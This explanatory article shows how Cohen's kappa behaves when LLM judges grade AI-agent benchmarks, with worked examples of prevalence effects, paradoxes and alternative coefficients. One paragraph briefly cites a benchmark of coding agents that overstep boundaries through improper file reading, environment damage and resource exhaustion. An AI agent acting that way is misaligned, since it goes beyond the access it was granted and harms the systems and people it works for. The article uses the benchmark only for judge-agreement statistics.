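# Reliability of LLM judges in agent benchmarks: why kappa can fall while raw agreement rises

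## How language models grade agents, and how their agreement with other raters is measured

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by clicking, typing, running commands or calling other software, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. An agent benchmark is a collection of such tasks, and its main score is usually the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded. Increasingly, a second language model decides whether each run succeeded. Researchers call this model an LLM judge (LLM stands for "large language model"), or simply a judge.

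A benchmark score is only as reliable as the judge that produced it. Benchmark designers usually defend their judge by having people grade a sample of the same runs and reporting how often the judge agrees with them. Many also report Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance. Kappa can fall while raw agreement rises, so a low kappa may mean that the judge is bad, or only that most runs in the sample ended the same way, and it takes some arithmetic to tell which.

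### One task, from instruction to verdict

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 133 tasks in a simulated iPhone, whose 26 apps contain the data of one fictional user. One task asks the agent to check the user's notes, chats and mail to find out whose birthday is coming up, then buy a gift within budget and make a restaurant reservation. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as tapping or typing text. In one run, the agent found the birthday and bought the gift but reached the 50-step limit before booking dinner.

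A step is one action by the agent and the response to that action. The trajectory is the full record of the run: messages, tool calls, results and final output.

The judge in iOSWorld is GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model. Its prompt contains the instruction, every action in order, a screenshot taken before each action, a screenshot of the end state, the agent's final answer, and a list of criteria specific to the task. The model must return a verdict on the whole run and on each criterion, with its reasons. The prompt defines success as the goal being "fully and completely achieved", and the birthday run, which met half of its criteria, failed.

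### Why benchmarks use a judge at all

A program is a better grader than a language model when it can do the job. Many computer-use benchmarks give each task a script that checks the address of the final web page, a field in the site's database or the contents of a file (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, *AgentHorizon*, 2026). These scripts give the same answer every time, but they are hard to write when a task has several valid outcomes. For example, a correct spreadsheet may list its records in a different order from the reference copy, and a logo may satisfy the user without matching a reference image pixel for pixel. Scripts also scale badly to new tasks and apps because somebody has to engineer one for every task (Wang, Gu and colleagues, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, 2026).

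People can handle such cases, but slowly. In AgentHorizon, one review pass over 850 recordings took contributors 212.5 hours, or fifteen minutes per recording. GPT-5.5, the best agentic judge that Lù and colleagues tested, cost about 40 cents per trajectory.

Reading a trajectory is hard for a model too. AgentHorizon, a benchmark for judges rather than agents, uses only trajectories recorded by people. One of them has 115 steps in two graphics programs, Inkscape and GIMP. The instruction was to make a logo with a triangular accent, but the recording shows a pentagon. The recoloring and export then go as requested, so the result looks finished. The right verdict is "fail", and a judge will reach it only by comparing the shape on the canvas with the request.

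### Direct and agentic judges

A direct judge, such as the one in iOSWorld, receives the whole trajectory in one prompt. Because long runs produce a lot of material, Lù and colleagues shrink each screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels for their direct judges. For models that cannot take so much input, they also merge every four frames into one image. Some prompt-based graders see less than the full record. Among the methods that Wang and colleagues compare, one shows the model only the last screenshot with its list of interface elements. Another has a model split the task into necessary sub-goals and then look for each of them in a moving window of screenshots.

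An agentic judge uses tools to search the trajectory or inspect the environment before it gives its verdict. Lù and colleagues put the trajectory into files and tell the judge to open the text log first, then consult the screenshots or structured data where the log is ambiguous. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, made about 19 tool calls and opened about 12 images per trajectory, while the median trajectory has 121 steps. Such a judge can examine individual frames closely but leaves most unopened, so its errors depend partly on which ones it opens. Wang and colleagues describe newer systems in which the judge itself operates the device to collect evidence.

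### Verdicts on outcomes, rubric items and steps

Judges also differ in how much of a run each verdict covers. An outcome verdict is a single pass or fail for the whole run, and a success rate is the share of runs that pass. A rubric breaks the task into criteria, each of which the judge marks as met or unmet; iOSWorld has between 4 and 13 per task. Rubrics show partial progress that an outcome verdict doesn't show. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest agent in iOSWorld, met 81% of the criteria on average and passed 52% of the tasks. In one run, GPT-5.4 correctly reported a taxi fare and arrival time but never pressed the button to request the ride, so it scored 0.80 on the rubric and failed the task.

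Verdicts on single steps are even more fine-grained. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a run may have hundreds of steps, and for each one the judge has to identify which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

A judge's results also depend on how its smaller verdicts are combined into larger ones. Jang and colleagues tried a version of their judge that looked at each step separately and counted a criterion as met if any step seemed to meet it. One lenient verdict was therefore enough, and no later step could reverse it. This version accepted 188 criteria that human graders had rejected, compared with 79 for the judge that read the whole trajectory.

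### The two-by-two table

To check a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, which may come from a human, a program or another model. If every verdict and label is either pass or fail, four counts describe the whole comparison. In an invented sample of 200 runs, 100 are true passes and 100 are true failures. The judge passes 80 of the true passes and fails 90 of the true failures.

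| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: pass | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Reference: fail | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Four quantities come straight from this table:

- **Raw agreement** is the share of items on which the two raters give the same verdict: (80 + 90) / 200 = 85%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly positive items that the judge labels positive: 80 / 100 = 80%. Many agent papers call it recall.
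- **Specificity** is the share of truly negative items that the judge labels negative: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- **Prevalence**, or the base rate, is the share of items whose reference label is positive: 100 / 200 = 50%.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how the judge grades each kind of run, and prevalence describes the mix of passes and failures in the sample. Raw agreement depends on all three because it is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of passes and failures.

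"True" here means only "according to the reference". Human graders also disagree with each other. Before discussing their differences, pairs of annotators recruited by Wang and colleagues gave the same verdict on a run 88.4% of the time.

Raw agreement also hides which way a judge errs. The judge in the table is strict: it wrongly fails 20 runs and wrongly passes 10. A lenient judge with those two numbers exchanged would also agree with the reference on 85% of runs. Real judges differ in just this way. On the harder part of AgentHorizon, Qwen 3.6 27B, used as a direct judge, accepted 93.8% of the true passes and rejected 61.5% of the true failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, used as an agentic judge, accepted 65.6% and rejected 89.7%. The two rates average out almost identically for both judges (77.6% and 77.7%), yet one judge would flatter most agents and the other would sell the good ones short. Rao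 and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, therefore ask researchers to publish the four counts, or at least precision and recall, next to any single coefficient. (Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct, here 80 of 90.)

A judge may return garbled output or reply that it cannot tell, and these answers don't fit into the table. Rao and Callison-Burch describe three common treatments of "cannot assess" verdicts: dropping the item, counting it as a negative, or keeping a third category. Each treatment measures something different, but authors rarely stated their choice in the 24 papers Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed. Lù and colleagues state that they count every missing or malformed verdict as an error.

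### What Cohen's kappa adds

Two raters will agree on some items even if their verdicts are unrelated. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two people who sort utterances into statements and requests for information, where 95% of the utterances are statements. If each person used the label "statement" 95% of the time but applied it at random, they would agree on 90.5% of the items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. Chance agreement also depends on the number of categories. Two raters who pick labels at random with equal probability agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. Raw agreement figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

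The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed his remedy in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). It begins with chance agreement, the agreement one would expect if two raters kept their own verdict rates but judged independently. Kappa is then

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The denominator of kappa is the largest possible agreement beyond chance, and the numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals the chance level, and negative when it is below chance.

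In the table above, the reference passes 50% of the runs and the judge passes 45%. If the verdicts were independent, both would pass 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the runs and both would fail 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5%. Chance agreement is the sum, 50%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

Chance agreement is a baseline computed from the row and column totals, whether or not the judge actually guesses. Kappa therefore depends on how common each verdict is as well as on the judge's errors.

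Jang and colleagues compared their judge with human graders on 1,094 rubric criteria, and their published figures allow the same calculation. The human graders marked about 67% of the criteria as met. The judge wrongly accepted 79 criteria and wrongly rejected 69, which leaves roughly 664 that both sides marked as met and 282 that both marked as unmet. Sensitivity is about 91% and specificity about 78%. Raw agreement is 86.5%, chance agreement is 56%, and kappa is 0.69, which matches the value they report. Raw agreement is a little higher than in the invented example, but kappa is a little lower because chance agreement is 56% rather than 50%.

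A kappa value also applies only to the kind of verdict it was calculated from, such as verdicts on individual criteria or on whole tasks. For whole tasks, Jang and colleagues report 89% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.77. *iPrefBench* (2026), another benchmark for phone agents, also reports both levels, with 95.7% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.89 for criteria, and 97.0% and 0.94 for tasks. A paper that validates its judge on criteria but publishes task success rates has not tested the judge on the kind of verdict it publishes.

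Early work on LLM judges relied on raw agreement. In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time on tests including MT-Bench. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) later put kappa at about 0.48 for a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, far below the 0.70 that the same agreement gives in the balanced table. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had already shown a similar gap in the grading of quiz answers. As a judge, Llama-3 8B agreed with humans well over 80% of the time but scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a statistic closely related to kappa.

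### "Moderate", "substantial" and other labels

Papers usually describe a kappa value with an adjective, and most of these adjectives trace back to a scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Landis and Koch were comparing two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis and wanted consistent words for their results. The statistician Douglas Altman later adapted the scale, and *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* shows both versions side by side.

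Landis and Koch call a kappa below zero "poor", one from 0 to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Altman kept the cut-offs but changed "slight" to "poor", "substantial" to "good" and "almost perfect" to "very good", and gave no label to values below zero.

Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their one example. The cut-offs are not based on any experiment, and none of them marks the point at which a judge becomes good enough to rank agents. How much agreement is enough depends on the use. A judge can make many errors and still separate a very strong agent from a very weak one, but those errors would make a comparison between two close competitors unreliable.

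Papers still use the labels despite that caution. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on agents' tool calls, uses them with slightly different boundaries, and Jang and colleagues call the 0.77 in iOSWorld "substantial". *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) describes kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 on subgoals as "almost perfect", but its human check counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, which can only raise the figures. A single label also hides differences between raters. The 0.77 in iOSWorld comes from four annotators who each graded between 26 and 47 runs. The judge's kappa against them ranges from 0.64 to 0.92, so its agreement is "substantial" or "almost perfect" depending on the annotator.

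## Why kappa falls when most runs get the same verdict

The judge in the invented table passes 80% of true passes and fails 90% of true failures. Suppose it keeps those rates on 200 runs from a harder benchmark, of which 10 are true passes and 190 are true failures. It then passes 8 of the true passes and fails 171 of the true failures.

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: pass | 8 | 2 | 10 |
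| Reference: fail | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Raw agreement rises from 85% to 89.5%. The reference passes 5% of the runs and the judge passes 13.5%, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.135 + 0.95 × 0.865 = 82.9%, compared with 50% in the balanced sample. Kappa therefore falls from 0.70 to (0.895 − 0.829) / (1 − 0.829) = 0.39. Only the runs have changed, but the judge's agreement with the reference drops from "substantial" to "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

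The drop is easier to follow if one counts disagreements. Kappa can also take the form

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement).

In the balanced sample, the judge and the reference disagree on 15% of runs, and chance alone would make them disagree on 50%, so kappa is 1 − 15/50 = 0.70. In the skewed sample, they disagree on 10.5% of runs, and chance alone would make them disagree on 17.1%, so kappa is 1 − 10.5/17.1 = 0.39. Kappa falls because chance disagreement drops by about two thirds, while observed disagreement drops by less than a third. The gap between raw agreement and kappa, which *Reliability without Validity* calls "kappa deflation", grows from 0.15 to 0.51.

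Kappa can be low even when the sample is large. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) sorts failed commercial recommendations from OpenAI and Anthropic models by the stage at which they failed. The comparison covers 7,763 failures for each provider, and 96 to 97% of them fall in the first stage. The two providers' labels match 95.1% of the time, but 93.0% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa is only 0.29.

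In a skewed sample, a rater can score well on raw agreement without examining any runs. A program that marked all 200 runs as failures would agree with the reference 95% of the time, more often than the working judge does, but its kappa would be zero. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* makes the same point with three observers. Observer A says "yes" to 20 subjects out of 100. Observer B says "yes" to 10 of those 20 and to 10 of the other 80, while observer C says "no" to everybody. Both agree with A on 80 subjects, but kappa is 0.37 for B and zero for C.

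### Kappa from prevalence and the judge's error rates

Let p be the prevalence of true passes, s1 the judge's sensitivity and s0 its specificity. The judge passes a share s1 of the true passes and a share 1 − s0 of the true failures, so its overall pass rate is

q = p·s1 + (1 − p)(1 − s0).

The share of runs passed by both the judge and the reference is p·s1. If their verdicts were unrelated, it would be p·q. The difference, p(s1 − q), simplifies to p(1 − p)J, where J = s1 + s0 − 1 is Youden's J, the judge's pass rate on good runs minus its pass rate on bad ones. Here J is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. If a judge passes good and bad runs equally often, J is zero and its verdicts carry no information about which runs are good.

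The same algebra for runs that both sides fail gives the same excess over chance, so raw agreement minus chance agreement is 2p(1 − p)J. The denominator of kappa, one minus chance agreement, is the probability that unrelated raters would disagree: one passes and the other fails. Hence

kappa = 2p(1 − p)J / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

Medical statisticians have long used this relationship to study diagnostic tests, with a disease in place of a successful run. Suzuki (2006), in *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, writes kappa in terms of the same three quantities. Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad (2024), in *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio*, give a more general version, which they trace to Kraemer's work. In this version, the user can weight one kind of error more heavily than the other, and the formula reduces to Cohen's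 kappa when both count equally.

At a prevalence of 50% the denominator is exactly 0.5 whatever the judge's pass rate, and kappa equals J. That is why the balanced table gave 0.70. For other prevalences it helps to divide the top and bottom of the formula by p(1 − p):

kappa = 2J / [1 + J + (1 − s0)(1 − p)/p + (1 − s1)p/(1 − p)].

The formula multiplies the judge's false-pass rate, 1 − s0, by the ratio of true failures to true passes, and the miss rate, 1 − s1, by the inverse ratio. In the balanced sample both ratios are 1, so the denominator is 1.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 2.0. In the skewed sample there are 19 true failures for each true pass, so the 10% false-pass rate adds 1.9 to the denominator, while the 20% miss rate adds only about 0.01.

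So false passes account for the whole drop. Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad show that kappa is a weighted average of a chance-corrected sensitivity and a chance-corrected specificity. When passes become rare, the invented judge's chance-corrected sensitivity rises from 0.64 to 0.77, but its chance-corrected specificity falls from 0.78 to 0.26 and gets most of the weight. The same problem is visible in the table, where 19 of the judge's 27 passes are wrong. Statisticians disagree about whether those 19 runs should lower kappa so much.

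As true passes become rarer still, the multiplier on false passes grows without limit and kappa goes to zero. The miss rate has the same effect when nearly every run succeeds. Any judge that makes both kinds of error, however rarely, will therefore have a kappa near zero if the sample is skewed enough in either direction. If a judge makes only one kind of error, its kappa goes to zero at only one extreme. For example, a judge that never passed a bad run but missed a fifth of the good ones would have a kappa of 0.80 in a balanced sample, and this would rise towards 0.89 as true passes became rare.

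Prevalence cannot make kappa negative, though. Everything in the formula except J is positive, so kappa has the same sign as J. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, reports kappas between its human annotators and its Gemini-3-Flash judge of 0.85 for improper file reading, −0.01 for damage to the environment and −0.02 for exhausting resources. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of those violations. Rarity explains why the values are so close to zero, but the minus sign means that the judge flagged a smaller share of the real violations than of the clean runs. With only a few violations in the sample, this is usually because the judge missed all of them.

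*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes a table in which most subjects get the same verdict. Two raters both say "yes" to 90 subjects, each says "yes" alone to 5 more, and they never agree on a "no". Raw agreement is 90%, but kappa is −0.05.

### How fast kappa falls

The table below applies the formula to three judges. The first two are each equally accurate on good and bad runs, so their raw agreement stays constant at every prevalence, at 99% for the first and 90% for the second. The third is the judge from the worked example.

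| True passes | Kappa, s1 = s0 = 0.99 | Kappa, s1 = s0 = 0.90 | Raw agreement, s1 = 0.8, s0 = 0.9 | Kappa, s1 = 0.8, s0 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.80 | 85.0% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.77 | 87.0% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.72 | 88.0% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.59 | 89.0% | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.43 | 89.5% | 0.39 |
| 2% | 0.79 | 0.24 | 89.8% | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.14 | 89.9% | 0.12 |

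Moderate skew lowers kappa only slightly. When one outcome makes up 60% of the sample, the judge with two 90% rates loses less than 0.01 of its kappa. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, warn that the paradox begins to show above 60%, which seems much too early. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, fix raw agreement at 88% and find kappa most stable when prevalence is between 25% and 75%, which fits the table better.

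*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* goes too far in the other direction when it states that if one category is small, kappa "will almost always be small, no matter how good the agreement is". The 99% judge still gets a kappa of 0.90 when only one run in twenty succeeds. Kappa depends on how large the false-pass rate is relative to the prevalence. When the two are equal, an otherwise nearly perfect judge gets a kappa of about two thirds, as the 99% judge does at a prevalence of 1%. When the false-pass rate is twice the prevalence, kappa cannot exceed one half. A benchmark on which agents succeed 5% of the time therefore needs a judge with a false-pass rate well below 5% to get a high kappa.

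At a prevalence of 1%, kappa also depends on the kind of error a judge makes, as well as the amount. Suzuki compares the judge in the last column with one that has the sensitivity and specificity swapped, to 0.9 and 0.8. Both have a J of 0.70 and a kappa of 0.70 in a balanced sample. At 1%, the second judge has a kappa of 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the first, because it makes twice as many false passes.

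### When raw agreement and kappa move in opposite directions

Raw agreement is much simpler than kappa. It is

p·s1 + (1 − p)s0 = s0 + p(s1 − s0),

a straight line that runs from the judge's specificity, when every run is a failure, to its sensitivity, when every run is a success. It rises whenever the class that the judge grades better becomes more common. The invented judge is better at recognising failures, so its raw agreement climbs towards 90% as the benchmark gets harder. If it were equally good at both, raw agreement would not move at all.

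Kappa follows a curve with a single peak. The peak is where the ratio of true passes to true failures equals the square root of (1 − s0)/(1 − s1). For a judge with equal error rates, that is at 50%. For the invented judge it is at about 41% true passes, where kappa is 0.71, a hair above its value in the balanced sample. (Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad write that kappa increases with prevalence, but for Cohen's version this is true only up to the peak.)

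Raw agreement therefore rises while kappa falls when the prevalence moves away from kappa's peak and towards the class that the judge grades better. For the invented judge, this happens as the share of true passes falls below 41%. Skew towards passes would lower both numbers. If 190 of the 200 runs were true passes, raw agreement would be 80.5% and kappa 0.25.

Kappa will fall while raw agreement rises when a strict judge grades a hard benchmark, where most runs fail, or a lenient judge grades an easy one. Long tasks tend to be hard because an agent has more chances to go wrong, so this pattern is most likely to appear when strict judges grade long trajectories.

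The two AgentHorizon judges with nearly equal averages make a good test because they also have the same J, 0.55. The results below assume that the error rates of the strict judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the lenient one, Qwen 3.6 27B, would not change with prevalence.

| True passes | Gemini: raw agreement | Gemini: kappa | Qwen: raw agreement | Qwen: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 0.44 | 65% | 0.22 |
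| 50% | 78% | 0.55 | 78% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 68% | 0.24 | 91% | 0.51 |

When the share of true passes falls from 50% to 10%, the strict judge's raw agreement rises by nine points while its kappa falls by 0.11. When the share rises from 50% to 90%, the lenient judge's raw agreement rises by thirteen points and its kappa falls by 0.04. Which judge has the higher kappa also depends on the runs, so a team choosing by kappa would pick Qwen on an easy benchmark and Gemini on a hard one.

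### Feinstein and Cicchetti's two paradoxes

Medical researchers encountered these effects long before anyone used language models as judges. Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes in *High agreement but low kappa* (1990), and most later discussions go back to their four tables. Hertzberg, Xu and Haber reprint all four in *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen’s Kappa* (2006). Each table shows how observers A and B classified 100 subjects as "yes" or "no".

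| Table | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answers | 40 | 6 | 9 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Mostly "yes" | 80 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
| Similar "yes" rates (70% and 60%) | 45 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 60% | 54% | 0.13 |
| Different "yes" rates (30% and 60%) | 25 | 5 | 35 | 35 | 60% | 46% | 0.26 |

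The top two rows show the first paradox. The observers agree on 85 subjects in both, but kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.32 when most answers are "yes". Gwet (2002) works through both calculations in *Kappa Statistic is not Satisfactory for Assessing the Extent of Agreement* and finds a value as low as 0.32 hard to justify.

However, these two rows differ in the observers' error rates as well as in the mix of subjects. If A's answers are the reference, B recognises 45 of the 54 "no" cases (83%) in the balanced table but only 5 of 15 (33%) in the other. With so few "no" cases, raw agreement could stay at 85% only if B became much worse at recognising them. If the error rates had stayed as they were in the balanced table, kappa would have fallen to 0.57 with A as the reference, or to 0.42 with B as the reference. Either way, the skew explains part of the drop and poorer recognition of the rare class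 explains the rest. The best-known illustration of the paradox therefore mixes two effects, whereas the worked example with 200 runs isolates prevalence by holding the error rates constant and letting raw agreement change.

The same problem arises in the data from Kowalska and colleagues. Two veterinary ophthalmologists examined 60 dogs for an eye abnormality and decided whether each eye was healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes (88%), but only one of those agreements was a rejection, and kappa was 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then rebalanced the data by moving 25 eyes from "both accept" to "both reject", which left raw agreement at 88% and raised kappa to 0.77. They attribute the rise to prevalence, but the change also gives the examiners 25 new agreements about severely affected eyes, the cases on which they had struggled.

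The examiners accepted about nine in ten of the same dogs' right eyes, a similar skew, but they disagreed on only one eye in 58, and kappa was 0.91. Kowalska and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sides mainly to the number of disagreements. A skewed sample therefore doesn't lower kappa by itself, but it makes each disagreement lower kappa more. It also makes kappa less precise, because the value depends on a few rare cases. For the left eyes, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.38.

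Some low kappas attributed to the paradox have a simpler cause. Zec and colleagues asked three evaluators whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or communities. Raw agreement was 84%, but a version of kappa for several raters was 0.04, which the paper attributes to the paradox. However, one evaluator had labelled all 57 trials "individual". An evaluator who never uses the second label has a kappa of zero with any colleague who does, for the same reason that the program that fails every run has a kappa of zero.

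The bottom two rows of the table show the second paradox. The observers agree on 60 subjects in both rows, but kappa is higher in the row where B says "yes" twice as often as A than in the row where their "yes" rates are close. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, argues that most researchers would expect the opposite.

The explanation again lies in chance agreement. If two raters have an average "yes" rate of m and their rates differ by d, chance agreement is

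m² + (1 − m)² − d²/2.

A difference in rates therefore lowers chance agreement, so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa. Hertzberg and colleagues defend this on the grounds that raters with different habits are less likely to agree by accident, so their agreement probably has some other cause. The effect is small unless the difference is large, because the formula squares the difference. A difference of 10 percentage points lowers chance agreement by 0.5 points, and a difference of 30 lowers it by 4.5 points.

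Even in Feinstein and Cicchetti's tables, the gap between the raters' "yes" rates accounts for only about half of the difference in kappa. The second row is also more balanced, with an average "yes" rate of 45% rather than 65%. Scott's pi ignores the gap because it averages the two rates before computing chance agreement, yet it still rises from 0.12 to 0.19 in Gwet's calculation. In another pair of tables, Shankar and Bangdiwala hold raw agreement at 90% and get a kappa of 0.44 when both raters say "yes" 90% of the time, but 0.74 when their rates are 80% and 70%. They treat this as an instance of the second paradox, but nearly all of the difference comes from balance, since two raters who both said "yes" 75% of the time would get 0.73 at the same raw agreement.

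The second paradox matters for benchmarks because a judge with a higher kappa can produce a less accurate success rate. If B is the reference and A is the judge, the reference passes 60% of the runs in both rows. A benchmark would report a success rate of 70% using the judge with a kappa of 0.13, and 30% using the judge with a kappa of 0.26. The judge with the higher kappa does separate good runs from bad ones better (its J is 0.29 instead of 0.13), but its success rate is off by 30 percentage points instead of 10. Kappa should therefore not be the only evidence that a judge's success rates are accurate.

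Rao and Callison-Burch describe kappa as penalising a judge whose pass rate differs from the human one. They compare kappa with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two sets of pass/fail verdicts, and prove that a positive kappa equals phi when the pass rates match and is lower when they don't. In the last row of the table, phi is 0.31 and kappa is 0.26. In the row above, where the rates are closer, both are 0.13. Their result doesn't contradict the second paradox, because Feinstein and Cicchetti hold raw agreement constant instead of comparing kappa with phi.

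### When the reference labels contain errors

The formula assumes the reference labels are correct. If the reference is a person who also makes mistakes, kappa starts lower and falls faster. Gwet calculates kappa for two raters with their own sensitivity and specificity, whose errors on a given item are unrelated. The numerator then contains the product of the two raters' J values. If each rater is right 90% of the time, kappa is 0.64 in a balanced sample (0.8 × 0.8), compared with 0.80 for one such rater against a perfect reference. It falls to 0.39 at a prevalence of 10% and to 0.25 at 5%.

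When both raters have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, their raw agreement rises from 75% to 81% as prevalence drops from 50% to 5%, while kappa falls from 0.49 to 0.20. A judge with a kappa of 0.20 against human graders on a very hard benchmark may therefore be as accurate as the humans.

That calculation depends on the two raters making errors independently. Thompson and Walter (1988), who studied how kappa relates to the accuracy of each measurement, warned that errors may not be independent. A human and a language model might both overlook the same wrong digit in a spreadsheet. Such shared errors count as agreement, so they raise kappa without making either rater more accurate.

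### Comparing kappas from different samples

Kappa depends on the mix of runs used to measure it. Thompson and Walter concluded that researchers should test reliability in a population that resembles the one where they will use the measurement. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* adds that a sample with extra cases from a rare category will give a higher kappa than the population would. A benchmark team might well build such a sample, since a random draw from a hard benchmark contains few successes to check. The invented judge would then have a kappa of 0.70 on the validation set but only 0.39 on the runs it goes on to grade.

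Readers can undo the effect of prevalence if a paper reports the pass rates of the judge and the reference alongside kappa. Rearranging the formula gives

J = kappa × [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] / [2p(1 − p)],

and the two rates follow from it: sensitivity is q + (1 − p)J, and specificity is 1 − q + pJ. For the skewed sample, p is 0.05, q is 0.135 and kappa is 0.388 before rounding. J comes out at 0.70, sensitivity at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90, the same as in the balanced sample.

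## Alternatives to kappa and the dispute over which to trust

Many researchers who work with skewed samples report a different coefficient instead of kappa. On the balanced sample of 200 runs, the choice hardly matters because nearly every coefficient is 0.70. On the skewed sample, where the same judge makes errors at the same rates, the coefficients range from 0.30 to 0.87. The last column below is for a program that marks every run as a fail when 5% actually pass.

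| Measure | Balanced sample | Skewed sample | Program that fails every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 85% | 89.5% | 95% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| PABAK | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.70 | 0.45 | undefined |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.30 | undefined |

### PABAK and AC1

PABAK, short for "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa", is the simplest replacement. For pass/fail verdicts it is

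PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1.

PABAK is kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50% for every sample, as if both raters tossed coins. With k categories, chance agreement is 1/k. The skewed sample gives 2 × 0.895 − 1 = 0.79. Raw agreement is the formula's only input, so PABAK adds no information to it. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, call PABAK a centred version of accuracy and deny that it is unbiased in any meaningful way.

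A threshold for PABAK is therefore equivalent to a threshold for raw agreement. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of legal simulations, treats a PABAK of at least 0.70 as strong agreement between its judge and human annotators, which on a pass/fail question is at least 85% raw agreement. If 85% of the items had the same correct verdict, a judge could reach the threshold by giving that verdict every time.

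AC1 is Gwet's replacement for kappa. It keeps kappa's form but changes the chance term to 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of the two raters' pass rates. In the skewed sample, m is 9.25%, so the chance term is 2 × 0.0925 × 0.9075 = 16.8%, compared with 82.9% for kappa. AC1 is therefore (0.895 − 0.168) / (1 − 0.168) = 0.87.

*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) explains the model of rating behind the formula. Gwet assumes that a rater is certain about some items and tosses a fair coin for the rest. An agreement counts as chance only if at least one rater tossed a coin, and in those cases the two agree half the time. How often raters toss coins can't be observed, so Gwet estimates it from the verdicts as 4m(1 − m), and the chance term is half that estimate. The estimate is 100% when half the verdicts are passes and close to zero when nearly all verdicts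 are the same, so under AC1 a lopsided set of verdicts implies that the raters were mostly certain.

### Splitting kappa into PABAK and two indices

Two further numbers connect these coefficients to kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala define the prevalence index (PI) as the number of items both raters pass minus the number both fail, divided by the sample size. The bias index (BI) is the difference between the two raters' pass rates. A little algebra then gives

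kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²).

In the skewed sample, PI is (8 − 171) / 200 = −0.815 and BI is (2 − 19) / 200 = −0.085. Their squares are 0.664 and 0.007, so kappa is (0.79 − 0.664 + 0.007) / (1 − 0.664 + 0.007) = 0.133 / 0.343 = 0.39, as before. The prevalence index accounts for almost all of the gap between PABAK and kappa; without the bias index, kappa would be 0.37. In the balanced sample, the two indices are equal in size, so their squares cancel and kappa equals PABAK.

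AC1 fits the same scheme:

AC1 = (PABAK + PI²) / (1 + PI²).

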